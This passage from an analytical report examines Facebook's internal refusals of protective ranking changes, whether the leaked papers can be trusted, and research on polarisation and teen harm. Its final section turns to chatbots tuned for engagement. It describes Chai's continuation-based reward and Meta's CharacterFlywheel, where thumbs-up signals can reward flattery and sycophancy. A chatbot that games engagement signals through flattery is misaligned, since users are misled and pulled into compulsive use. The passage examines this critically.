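| Clicks on ads | −0.92% (± 0.30) | −0.43% (± 0.31) |
| Share of ads clicked | −0.61% (± 0.32) | −0.20% (± 0.27) |

Instagram probably lost revenue, but the loss could have been anywhere from 0.1 to 1.9 per cent. Its users saw about as many ads as before and clicked on fewer. The Facebook test was too imprecise to show whether revenue rose or fell, because its margin of error includes both a gain of 2 per cent and a loss larger than Instagram's. It did detect falls in sessions, News Feed views and posts. Engagement also fell on Instagram, among both teenagers and users as a whole.

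Teenagers on both platforms noticed "positive impacts on themselves, and on others". Older Facebook users gained much less, mainly because few of them had worried about likes. Users of all kinds also lost the like counts they had relied on to find popular posts. One participant explained that a meme might be worth reading if it showed a hundred thousand likes, but not if it showed no number.

The researchers tentatively recommended launching the feature on Instagram, citing very positive reactions from policymakers, journalists and academics. They admitted that their findings did not strongly support a launch and that it was "a judgment call". They recommended stopping on Facebook because likes were "not a top concern for people" and the feature did little to change the concern that existed. Teenagers made up only about 5 per cent of Facebook's users, so the benefit to them barely affected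 the average across all users. The discussion paper criticises this as giving a vulnerable minority less weight than the majority.

Instagram planned to launch hidden like counts in March 2020 but didn't. A later internal document listed two options, launching the feature after more research and adjustments or blocking it because it had failed to meet commercial targets, including revenue. Instagram finally released it in May 2021, off by default. The company said it was giving users a choice because some found hidden counts beneficial and others found them annoying.

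That explanation fits what the participants said, but the choice of default also mattered commercially. Few people change a default setting, so an optional feature would cost Instagram less than the version it tested, but also protect fewer teenagers. The documents don't show which consideration determined the decision. A former employee quoted in *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* said that nothing with such implications for advertising would go ahead without approval from the senior team, "namely Mark".

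Zuckerberg also rejected a 2019 proposal to disable beauty filters. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Fidji Simo, the head of the Facebook app, had both supported the proposal. In August 2021 Zuckerberg turned down a request for more staff to work on addiction, self-harm and bullying on the grounds that staffing was "too constrained". With $86 billion in annual revenue, the company had some control over that constraint.

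### News quality and the 2020 election

In the days after the November 2020 US presidential election, false stories about discarded ballots and miscounted votes were among the most popular news on Facebook. Employees proposed an emergency change that would give more weight in ranking to "news ecosystem quality", a secret score Facebook assigned to publishers based on signals about their journalism. The score normally had little influence on ranking. Zuckerberg agreed to the change.

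CNN, The New York Times and NPR became more visible, and highly partisan pages on both sides, such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats, became less visible. At a staff meeting the following week, workers asked whether this "nicer news feed" could stay. Guy Rosen, the executive who oversaw integrity, told reporters, "There has never been a plan to make these permanent." John Hegeman, who ran News Feed, said Facebook might roll back the changes but would learn from them.

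No one recorded engagement as the reason for ending the measure, and employees who wanted to keep it admitted that its effect on time spent was unclear. Rosen's position is also defensible, because a company makes an editorial decision when it gives its own secret scores more power over which newspapers two billion people see. The public may tolerate this during a contested election but object to it at other times.

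The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A whistleblower’s power* (2021) says one of the main revelations of the leaked papers was that Facebook lifted measures against hateful and deceptive content after the election. In December 2020 Facebook also disbanded Civic Integrity, the team that had worked on the election, and moved its staff into a larger group. Haugen, a member of the team, told Congress that this felt like a betrayal. After the attack on the Capitol on 6 January, Facebook hurriedly restored safety measures it had undone. "We’ve been fueling this fire for a long time," an employee wrote on an internal message board that day, according to NBC 6. It is impossible to know whether keeping the measures would have made a difference.

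### Fear of political backlash

Facebook had earlier dropped an update that would have favoured "high quality" news sources, based on trust ratings from polls of its users, according to an internal post of August 2019. The company wanted to avoid charges of "perceived anti-conservative bias" from "some quarters", according to the post. Facebook also kept inserting posts from highly partisan pages into people's feeds while it was trying to limit political content. Its news team proposed a fix in August 2020, but the public relations department and News Feed's policy team appear to have stopped it, again because they expected accusations of bias.

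After the 2016 election, Facebook told Gizmodo that it had not built and then withheld any News Feed change because of the change's potential impact on one political party. When Cameron and colleagues asked about the contrast with the 2019 post, a spokesperson declined to comment.

Roose and colleagues describe two more such disputes, citing people with knowledge of the discussions. A tool called "correct the record" would have notified users that they had interacted with false news and linked them to a fact-check. Facebook already did this for people who had shared misinformation about Covid-19. Two of the sources said policy executives vetoed extending it to other subjects because they feared that the notices would go disproportionately to people who shared stories from right-wing sites. The second tool detected "hate bait", posts that don't break the rules against hate speech but provoke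 many hateful comments. Facebook used it only in groups and excluded pages after the policy team concluded that it would mainly affect right-wing publishers there.

Rosen disputed both accounts, denying that Facebook had shelved either project over political concerns or because it reduced usage. He said that "correct the record" had been less effective than Facebook hoped, and that the company chose other ways to curb misinformation. He also said that extending the hate-bait detector to pages could punish publishers for what their followers wrote, and that hostile users could bury a page by spamming it with toxic comments. The spamming objection is sound, since anyone can comment on most pages while many groups choose their members. It doesn't rule out a political motive, because the policy team could have worried about politics while engineers worried about spam.

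Written evidence exists for one veto. In July 2020, staff proposed changes to the groups that Facebook recommends. *Political Influences on Content Policy*, a collection of examples that a departing data scientist posted to colleagues that December, quotes the objection that defeated the changes. The objection was that some producers would notice a drop in distribution, which was "likely to result in high-profile escalations" that could include accusations of bias against certain political entities during the election. The quoted passage doesn't mention engagement or effectiveness.

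The author attributed this to the company's structure. Public Policy, the department that dealt with governments, helped review significant changes to ranking, and its members would "commonly veto launches which have significant negative impacts on politically sensitive actors". It also oversaw the rules on content. Alex Stamos, the company's former security chief, had publicly made a similar criticism that May, arguing that it is hard to decide by abstract principles when your job is also to stop politicians from regulating or investigating you. The author proposed a firewall like the one newspapers maintain between journalists and the business side. Osborne told Bloomberg News, in *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content*, that the team setting the rules sought input from many departments, including those responsible for human rights, civil rights and safety.

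Colleagues who replied to the note were divided. One thought that Facebook already interfered too much with free speech and that its fact-checkers had their own political leanings. Another found the note's examples largely convincing but feared that following its advice "could hasten our own demise" and end all the good the company did.

Their fear had some basis. In June 2018 senior Republicans had met Facebook executives to complain about the ranking change, and Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's digital strategist, later called "healthy" a "cover word" for reducing the spread of conservative and Trump videos. Political retaliation can cost a company money through regulation, so Facebook may have rejected these fixes out of self-interest. But it would have rejected them even if they had not reduced engagement.

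### How the angry reaction lost its points

When Facebook introduced the MSI scale, at least one employee worried that rewarding emoji reactions would favour controversial posts, and colleagues agreed that it might. Facebook counted each emoji reaction, including anger, as five likes in 2017 and four in 2018. By 2019 data scientists had found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on civic and health misinformation and on toxic political posts. In April that year Facebook introduced a demotion for posts that drew a disproportionate share of angry reactions, though the leaked documents leave its use and effects unclear.

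That July, according to Merrill and Oremus, staff began circulating a proposal to count several reactions as no more than a like, or not at all. A version from late 2019 would have kept "love" and "sad" at a weight of four, because those were safer. The staff thought this was an easy fix with "fewer policy concerns" than detecting toxic comments automatically. It required executives to accept that different emotions could have different values. At the last minute, somebody stopped the plan to apply it worldwide.

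A staff member later wrote in a post that "the voice of caution won out", referring to caution about judging people's emotions. Employees had argued for this caution, with one calling anger a "core human emotion" and another saying posts that make people angry might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. The staff member who wrote the post may not have been involved in the decision. In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former integrity worker warned that many people who posted about such matters had no part in the decisions.

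Staff tried again during a debate about posts that might undermine democratic norms, and one person suggested removing the angry button, but the weights stayed the same. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to 1.5, and that September it cut angry to zero and raised love to 2. New research had shown that people consistently disliked receiving angry reactions to their own posts, whether from friends or strangers. Evidence of misinformation and toxicity had been available since the previous year, so a finding about users' enjoyment of the product was part of what finally changed the decision.

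Angry reactions were a small share of the total on Facebook. People clicked angry 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion clicks on love and 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, angry reactions counted as much as about 2 billion likes, while love reactions counted as much as 55 billion. The points made a difference on posts where angry reactions were concentrated. After Facebook cut the angry reaction's value to zero, data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active as before.

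### Limits on deep reshares

*The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, 2024) represents a post's spread as a tree, as researchers often do. The original post is the root, and each reshare adds a link. If Ana shares a stranger's video and her friend Ben reshares it from her, Ben's copy is at depth two. Ben's other friends may not know Ana or the person who made the video.

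The data scientist who proposed limiting deep reshares in April 2019 wanted fewer people to see them. According to a study quoted by Social Media Today, 38 per cent of all views of link posts containing misinformation came after two reshares, as did 65 per cent for photos. Pages got only about 20 per cent of their views from deep reshares, so the limit would not have affected most of their ordinary audience.

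Facebook did use depth demotions in emergencies in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, and staff found that they reduced inflammatory content. In the *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, Facebook planned to compare three measures in most of the countries it considered at highest risk, excluding the United States. One would slow posts that were moving quickly down a reshare chain, another would demote anything at depth two or beyond, and the third would remove downstream MSI for all content. The test would last a month and cover 4 per cent of users, with a quarter of them as a control group.

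Haugen and the company disagree about why Facebook didn't apply the depth limit everywhere. She told reporters that the limit would have left less material in circulation, and she called reshares "a crutch" that Facebook wasn't willing to give up. Osborne told Bloomberg News that Facebook used it only in rare cases because the limit treats all content equally and so affects harmless speech along with misinformation.

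The staff who designed the crisis test saw this same property as an advantage. Fact-checkers and automated detectors missed much of the dangerous material in the countries at risk, and a measure that ignored what a post said would catch it anyway. They also thought such a measure would be easier to defend, because Facebook wouldn't have to judge individual posts. Osborne's objection is stronger in a calm country with good fact-checking than in one close to violence, and Facebook's use of the limit roughly followed that distinction. Haugen's explanation may also be true, but she gave it in an interview, and in this case there is no document like Stepanov's memo to support it.

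Later research gives the sceptics some support. *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a three-month field experiment during the 2020 US election. Reshares increased the amount of political news people saw, but the researchers detected no effect on their beliefs or opinions. This is evidence against a large effect on American voters' opinions within three months, but it has little bearing on rumours that set off attacks in Sri Lanka.

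The author of the December 2020 note on political influence also doubted the method on technical grounds. After a discussion with Hegeman, he wrote a separate post arguing against "de-amplification", the general name for reducing the value of what happens downstream. In simplified form, Facebook's score for a post was:

score = *a* × (upstream value + *b* × downstream value)

Upstream value comes from what the viewer will do, and downstream value from what people will do after a reshare. An ordinary demotion shrinks the whole score by lowering *a*, while de-amplification lowers *b*.

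Suppose two posts each have a total value of 4 and are equally likely to be false. One gets 3 from the viewer and 1 from downstream, and the other gets 1 and 3. If engineers cut *b* from 1 to one half, the first post scores 3.5 and the second 2.5, so the second falls further even though it is no more likely to be false. The author argued that if Facebook wanted the most engagement for a given amount of harmful material, it should lower *a* for both posts according to their likely harm. He added that the downstream value should already be smaller for a suspect post, because the prediction models would learn that Facebook would also demote it in friends' feeds.

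A colleague replied that this assumed Facebook could tell which posts were harmful, when its detection of misinformation was often "awful". Without good detection, staff couldn't simply demote harmful posts more heavily, but they knew that reducing downstream virality worked. Another colleague, who had worked on de-amplification, agreed with much of the criticism but defended the method as a compromise between what was possible and what was ideal.

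The author suspected that compromise had an institutional cause: it was "difficult to get sign-off on simply turning up the dial" on demotions, so staff started projects nominally about what users valued, then chose among them mainly by how much harmful content they removed. He thought the same had happened with "P(Bad for the World)". He also warned that the arrangement was unstable. Experiments still gave teams full credit for downstream engagement, so an engineer could launch another signal that favoured the same clickbait and have it count as a success.

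### Reasons and outcomes

"Disputed" marks a reason that Facebook denied or explained differently.

| Proposal | Reason for refusal or change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Remove downstream MSI for all posts | Engagement: possible loss of MSI | Civic and health posts only in 2020; wider tests for political content in 2021 |
| Demote "manufactured virality" | Doubt about the benefit | Dropped as a priority |
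| Strongly demote posts "bad for the world" | Engagement: fewer sessions | Weaker version launched |
| Hide likes on Instagram | Commercial targets and mixed user feedback | Fourteen months late, off by default |
| Hide likes on Facebook | Little benefit to most users | Dropped |
| Keep the post-election weight on news quality | Facebook had meant it to be temporary | Rolled back |
| Favour high-quality news (2019) | Political backlash | Refused |
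| Extend "correct the record" | Political backlash (disputed) | Covid-19 only |
| Demote "hate bait" | Political backlash (disputed) | Groups only |
| Change group recommendations (July 2020) | Political backlash | Refused |
| Cut the value of angry reactions | Caution about judging emotions | Delayed; zero from September 2020 |
| Limit deep reshares | Less content, according to Haugen; harm to benign speech, according to Facebook | Rare use, including Sri Lanka and Ethiopia |

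## How far can the leaked record be trusted?

Most of what outsiders know about these refusals comes from documents that Haugen chose to copy, and she was looking for problems that Facebook had decided not to fix. Suppose executives refused ten fixes over three years to protect engagement. Somebody collecting refusals would leave with the same ten files whether staff had proposed 12 fixes or 100. Those files would prove that executives refused some fixes, but not what share they refused, so the leaked documents can't support Haugen's statement that Facebook "consistently" put its profits first.

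A leaked memo from April 2020 that records a refusal can't show whether executives changed their minds a year later. Ravi Iyer worked for more than four years on Facebook's effects on society. In *What Can We Learn from the First Studies*, Iyer and Schroeder (2023) write that Facebook eventually went beyond reactions and political posts and reduced the effect of comments and reshares on all posts, after finding that weaker rewards for engagement led to fewer bullying reports and fewer views of misinformation and violent images. This change resembles fixes that executives had earlier refused or delayed.

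### Which documents are strongest

The released copies omit authors' names and job titles, so readers often can't tell a director's view from a new recruit's. A former integrity employee told Platformer that most of the Facebook Papers are posts and comment threads from Workplace, a network where anyone could write about anything. Some people joined a discussion only because they were putting off work and an announcement had appeared in their feed, which Facebook's software also ranked for engagement. The employee still thought the papers were newsworthy, but wanted reporters to add more context. Facebook's executives had been making the same complaint since September 2021. The complaint served their interests, but it is harder to dismiss when it comes from someone who had worked on integrity.

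The best document on a refused fix is Stepanov's memo about downstream MSI. She was telling her own team what it could and couldn't do next, so she had a practical reason to report Zuckerberg's answer accurately. But the memo is still her account, and he might have put the condition about MSI less bluntly or given other reasons that she left out.

The summary of the "P(Bad for the World)" experiment is almost as strong. Colleagues could check its figures against Facebook's logs, and the team had no obvious reason to invent a fall in sessions that made its own result look worse. We do not know what an executive would have decided about the stronger demotion.

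The departing data scientist's note on political influence gives good evidence when it quotes a colleague's written objection that stopped a change to group recommendations. His claim that the policy department "commonly" vetoed such changes is weaker, because he was generalising from his own experience in support of a reform he wanted. Haugen's interviews and the anonymous accounts given to The New York Times have a similar weakness, because these people knew the company well but were explaining other people's motives after the event.

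Comment threads are the weakest evidence of why an executive made a decision, though they can show that somebody raised a concern. The employee who worried that points for emoji reactions would favour controversial posts may have had no influence on the formula, but the comment proves that someone at Facebook had thought of the risk when the company introduced the scale.

Meta generally answers that outsiders misread its research. According to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*, a senior data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company shouldn't publish its user research, because he had seen during a famous leak how people could misinterpret and misrepresent it. People do misread fragments, but Meta has the rest of the record and could publish whatever would correct a misreading. Its answers about particular fixes, such as Rosen's on hate bait, are more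 useful because outsiders can assess the reasoning. In these replies, the company disputed the documents' meaning but not their authenticity.

### Did the ranking change harm society?

The documents could be right that executives refused fixes in order to protect engagement, even if staff were wrong about the harm and the fixes would have done no good. Facebook's researchers could see which posts spread and hear what political parties told them, but they couldn't observe what Polish or American politics would have been like without the 2018 change.

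The largest experiments on Facebook's political effects took place around the 2020 US presidential election. Meta worked with academics led by Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker to alter the feeds of consenting American adults from 24 September to 23 December, and participants answered up to five surveys. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues tested a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. In another experiment from the same project, they hid all reshared posts. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues demoted posts from friends, groups and Pages that shared the participant's political leaning. The sample sizes for the first two experiments come from Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

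| Change to the feed | Participants | Effect on what people saw and did | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | 23,000 on Facebook, 21,000 on Instagram | More political and untrustworthy content; less uncivil content on Facebook; much less time on both | None detected |
| No reshares | 23,000 on Facebook | Much less political news, including from untrustworthy sources; fewer clicks and reactions | None detected, though participants knew less news |
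| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | Less uncivil content and misinformation; no significant change in time spent | None detected |

In the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, like-minded sources supplied 36.2 per cent of what the treated group saw and 53.7 per cent of what the control group saw. Sources with no clear leaning filled more of the difference than sources from the other political side did. Views of sources that repeatedly posted misinformation fell from 0.76 to 0.55 per cent of the total. But the researchers found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

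There are good reasons to doubt that a few months of a different feed would have changed many American voters' minds. In UT Austin News' *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023), Stroud and Tucker say they don't know why attitudes stayed the same. Three months may have been too short, people may have had other sources of information, or the platforms may have been around too long already. Neil Malhotra, another of the researchers, told Savchuk (2023), in *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*, that political attitudes are "very sticky". He thought people may have overstated social media's role in increasing polarisation, but didn't rule out that it had contributed in the past. Political content also made up only 6.9 per cent of what the median Facebook user viewed, so even a large change to the feed affected a small share of anyone's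 political information.

None of the three experiments compared the 2018 formula with the one it replaced. By the time they began, Facebook had already reduced downstream MSI for civic and health posts and was removing the points for angry reactions, so the control group's feed included some of the fixes staff had asked for. Removing all reshares also differed from limiting deep reshares, because it hid a friend's recommendation as well as a video that had passed through six strangers.

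These experiments also share a weakness of Facebook's own A/B tests, which can't detect a change that reaches all users at once, such as a party becoming more hostile. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials suit outcomes for separate individuals but not collective ones such as polarisation. Iyer and Schroeder apply this argument to Facebook, saying the experiments could not test whether rewarding engagement changes what publishers and politicians produce. The criticism is sound, but it isn't evidence of harm. The claim that the 2018 change divided societies still depends on parties' own accounts, research on changes over time such as Shaw's, and the incentive evident in the weights.

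Iyer and Schroeder also point to an internal Facebook study, with a larger sample, that found big ranking changes had no effect on users' well-being or sense that their time was meaningful. The staff concluded that such general surveys were a poor tool and recommended asking about specific experiences, such as whether someone had recently seen a certain kind of post. A sceptic could reply that the ranking changes may really have had no effect. But an AI developer would face the same problem if it tried to detect one bad habit in a chatbot by asking users how they felt in general.

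### Emergency measures during the experiment

Facebook changed its ordinary ranking while the experiments were under way. It introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the election, meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used a separate set of Meta's data to track views of more than a thousand news outlets. It found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. Those dates cover a little over half of the experimental period.

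This matters most for the comparison with a chronological feed. Guess and colleagues had reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content, which readers could easily take as a measure of Facebook's normal ranking. For every 100 views of such content in the chronological feed, there were about 59 in the algorithmic one. If the emergency measures cut the algorithmic feed's figure by 24 per cent throughout the experiment and didn't affect the chronological feed, the normal algorithm would have produced about 78. That is 22 per cent less than the chronological feed, about half the difference the experiment found. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently, and a surge of false election stories could have hidden part of the measures' effect.

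According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, the original researchers replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and that readers shouldn't extend the result to other periods. They said their paper had mentioned this limit and its overall conclusions stood. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* reports that the editor of *Science*, which published the experiment, thought no correction was warranted. Meta said it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Facebook had announced them publicly but the researchers hadn't discussed them much.

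The criticism makes the algorithm's apparent success against misinformation less impressive, but it doesn't show that the research missed an effect on attitudes. Meta's role is a separate reason for caution, because it paid the research costs and supplied 12 co-authors, though it could not block publication. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Prithvi Iyer, 2023) quotes Wagner's judgement that the research was rigorous, but that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that affected the academics' independence.

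Bagchi and colleagues also repeat a claim by Facebook employees that the company withdrew the emergency measures for the sake of growth. The employees' claim is weaker evidence than a record of the decision would be.

### What happens when people leave Facebook

Another way to look for harm is to pay people to stop using Facebook. Allcott and colleagues did this before the 2018 US midterm elections and published the results as *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). Users randomly chosen to deactivate their accounts for four weeks spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, but their political views were less polarised and their well-being was slightly better. After the experiment, they used Facebook much less than the control group.

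The 2020 election project repeated the test with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. On each platform, the researchers offered one group $150 to stay away for six weeks and the other $25 to stay away for one. This time they found no significant effect on polarisation. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) reports that leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, but that result was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* describes an experiment during the 2022 French presidential election. It also combines several such studies and estimates an improvement of 0.05 standard deviations.

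An effect of 0.05 or 0.06 would move an average person only about two places up in a line of 100. That is small for one person, though it could add up across billions of users, and some people may benefit much more than the average. In the 2020 Instagram experiment, the estimated improvement for women aged 18 to 24 was 0.111. The researchers recruited only adults, so their results are weak evidence about the teenagers at the centre of the later lawsuits. They also measured the effect of leaving Facebook altogether, including its messages, groups and baby photos, so they can't show how much of the harm came from ranking.

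### Project Mercury and the 2025 court filings

Lawyers for US school districts that are suing Meta and other social media companies say Meta ran a deactivation study of its own. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes their filing, which became public that November. In a 2020 project called Mercury, Meta's researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen and found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The plaintiffs allege that Meta then called off further work and told Congress it couldn't quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. They quote one employee who compared silence about the results to tobacco companies concealing what they knew about cigarettes.

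Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed. According to the plaintiffs, Meta's internal explanation was that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. This objection has some merit, because people know whether they have left Facebook, and someone who has read that it causes depression may expect to feel better without it. But the published experiments have the same weakness, and they found effects in the same direction. Mercury's basic finding is therefore plausible, whatever the quality of the study.

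The allegation that Meta buried the finding is harder to assess. In the same year, the company paid for the much larger deactivation experiments with outside academics and gave up the right to block their results, which is some evidence against a general policy of avoiding bad news. But Meta could have improved Mercury's method without stopping the project. Internal messages about the decision would help, but when the allegations appeared, the documents behind them were not public, and Meta had asked the court to strike those documents. Stone said the company objected only to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal.

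The filing also contains allegations that more closely resemble the refused ranking fixes. Horwitz (2025) reports in *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* that the plaintiffs say Meta blocked tests of youth safety features it feared might harm growth, and designed other safety features so that few people would use them. They also say that Meta's concerns about growth delayed, for years, its efforts to stop child predators from contacting minors. Stone replied that the plaintiffs relied on "cherrypicked quotes and misinformed opinions" and that Meta's safety measures for teenagers worked.

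If Meta did block tests, the evidence would have a gap. A test that never ran has no figures for engagement or harm, so there would be no summary like the one for "P(Bad for the World)". The record would contain mostly proposals that executives were at least willing to test.

The plaintiffs' evidence varies in strength as much as Haugen's. The Markup's *‘We’re basically pushers’* (2026) takes its title from a chat in which a researcher called Instagram a drug, which is one employee's opinion. The article also quotes a 2016 email in which Zuckerberg wrote that telling parents about teenagers' live videos would "probably ruin the product from the start". This is better evidence than even Stepanov's memo, because Zuckerberg himself gave a commercial reason for withholding a protection. The email doesn't show what Facebook finally did about notifying parents.

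### What reached the 2026 trials

Juries have now seen some of this material. Meta lost trials in New Mexico and Los Angeles in March 2026. TechDefused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms* says the evidence included a halted study in which reduced Facebook use lowered depression and anxiety, a description that matches Project Mercury. Swift and Yuan (2026) report that a former researcher testified in New Mexico that Meta valued engagement over young users' health. The Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million against Meta and Google to a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. According to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*, the jurors did not find Zuckerberg credible.

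Twenty-nine states took Meta to trial in Oakland in August 2026. Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026) reports that Béjar, a former employee, said a culture Zuckerberg had created made it "practically impossible" to deliver safety and well-being features. According to Fortune (2026), Meta's lawyer answered that much of the states' case was a disagreement about how the company should improve, and that the evidence would show its efforts had been meaningful.

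A trial lets the company question witnesses and supply missing context, which it couldn't do when newspapers first published the leaks. A trial can also bring out records that no whistleblower had. During Mosseri's testimony, the judge ruled that Meta had improperly redacted parts of a 2023 chat as legal advice when its lawyers had been giving business advice, MLex (2026) reports. The states also alleged that Meta's lawyers had pressed researchers to change their findings about harm, which the two sides were still disputing at a hearing described by MLex (2026). If the allegation is true, some internal reports understate the harm. Separately, Haugen's selection of documents probably makes refusals look more common than they were.

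A verdict about one young woman, or about child safety in one state, doesn't confirm every document the lawyers showed the jury. The trials were also mainly about children and product design, and had little bearing on whether the 2018 formula made politics more hostile.

### What can support a comparison with AI

The comparison with AI developers can rest on Stepanov's memo and the "P(Bad for the World)" summary, because both give engagement as the reason for a decision about a protective change. Project Daisy's test results add a useful case in which the benefits were uneven and the reasons for delay were mixed. Zuckerberg's 2016 email suggests that similar reasoning existed before the ranking change. The plaintiffs' claims about blocked safety tests are worth following up, but they need to be checked against the underlying documents.

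The leaked record can't show what share of protective changes Facebook refused, and it doesn't establish that the 2018 ranking change made whole societies more divided. The comparison with AI chatbots doesn't depend on either point. An AI company could reject a less flattering chatbot because people used it less, even if nobody had yet measured how much harm the flattery did.

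## How can tuning a chatbot create the same conflict?

An AI company can reject a less flattering chatbot at launch, but engagement may already have shaped the model by then. Developers can train on users' ratings, or on whether users kept talking. They can compare finished versions by how much people use them. After release, they can change the system prompt, what the chatbot remembers about each user, and whether it ends its replies with a question. Meta, which built MSI, has published detailed accounts of several of these methods, which are some of the best evidence on how they work in chatbots.

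### Chai's reward for longer conversations

Chai Research, a smaller company, had already trained on engagement in a simpler way. Its app lets people chat with characters designed to act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes training a reward model on labels taken from users' behaviour, without paying anyone to compare replies. In one scheme, a reply counted as good if the user sent another message, so the last reply of every conversation counted as bad. In another, a reply counted as bad if the user pressed a button to get a different one.

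The chatbot then drafted four replies to each message, and the app showed the one with the highest score. This lengthened conversations by up to 70 per cent in A/B tests. A 30-day test compared three versions of the reward model with having none:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
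| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model that lengthened conversations most was the worst of the three at bringing people back, so a developer who wants "engagement" has to decide which kind. These labels don't show whether a user left out of boredom or because they got what they wanted. If a character persuades someone to put the phone down and go to sleep, the first scheme labels that reply a failure because it ended the conversation.

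### Meta's CharacterFlywheel

Meta's method for its AI characters relies more on human judgement. Nie and colleagues started from Meta's Llama 3.1 model and made 15 versions, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. Each version went through roughly the same cycle:

1. Staff sample recent chats, filter them for privacy and safety, and remove near-duplicates. No single character may supply more than 3 per cent.
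2. Annotators read a character's description, a conversation and two possible replies, and choose the more engaging reply. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases.
3. Engineers train a preference model on these choices and other models on what users did.
4. Existing chatbots write several replies to each sampled message. The reply with the highest score becomes a training example if it passes a threshold.
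5. Engineers fine-tune a new chatbot on these examples and other data, then use reinforcement learning to raise its preference scores.
6. The new version goes through offline checks and a seven-day A/B test. After release, its chats supply the next round.

For the preference model that guides reinforcement learning, the training loss on one comparison is:

loss = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*_c) − *r*(*x*, *y*_r))

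σ is the earlier formula that turns a gap between two scores into a probability, and *x* is everything that came before the reply, including the system prompt and the character's instructions. The annotator chose reply *y*_c and rejected *y*_r, and *r* is the model's score for each. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. It is 0.69 when the two replies have equal scores, 0.13 when the chosen reply scores two points higher, and 2.13 when the chosen reply scores two points lower. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss.

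The scores in the formula measure whatever the annotators were judging, in this case how engaging a reply was. The formula has no term for truth or the user's interests. Meta could use the same formula to train a model to prefer honest corrections if it asked annotators a different question.

### Why Meta limited its use of behavioural signals

The engineers tried to predict continued chats, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, "love" reactions and written feedback. Continued chats and thumbs-up, the two signals that helped to select training examples, performed most consistently and largely agreed with the preference model in a small study. But the engineers did not use even these two as rewards in reinforcement learning, because a chatbot could raise the scores without giving better replies.

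Nie and colleagues found several reasons why a thumbs-up can be a poor measure of a reply's quality. Users often saved their thumbs-up for the final answer, even when an earlier clarifying question was useful, so the model learned to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. They also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and the engineers compared the result to ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. Romantic role-play and image requests drew different proportions of positive reactions, so a model could score a reply by the type of chat instead of by its quality. A happy moment earlier in the conversation could also raise the score of a poor reply.

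Using the signals only to select training examples reduces these problems, because selection is limited to replies that existing models have already written, while reinforcement learning keeps changing the chatbot in whatever direction raises the score. But even with selection, a preference for flattering goodbyes could still affect which examples the next version learns from.

### What the engagement tests measured

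Meta judged each version by engagement breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of days in the test on which a user engaged with the characters, averaged over all users in the group. Depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who engaged.

Suppose four people are in a seven-day test. One chats on seven days and sends 80 messages, another chats on three days and sends 20, a third chats on one day and sends five, and the fourth never chats. Breadth is 11 active days out of a possible 28, or 39 per cent. Depth is 105 messages divided by the three people who chatted, or 35. If the third person stops using the product, depth rises to 50 although nobody has sent more messages, while breadth falls to 36 per cent. Each measure corrects for a weakness in the other. But the first person's use would look like a success on both measures even if they sent 80 messages a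 week because they couldn't stop.

The eight versions tested after launch had these results, with approximate margins of error:

| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% (± 1.3) | +3.5% (± 4.4) |
| 9 | +1.7% (± 1.0) | +1.4% (± 4.5) |
| 10 | +2.1% (± 1.2) | +3.8% (± 3.5) |
| 11 | +4.5% (± 1.0) | +18.2% (± 2.5) |
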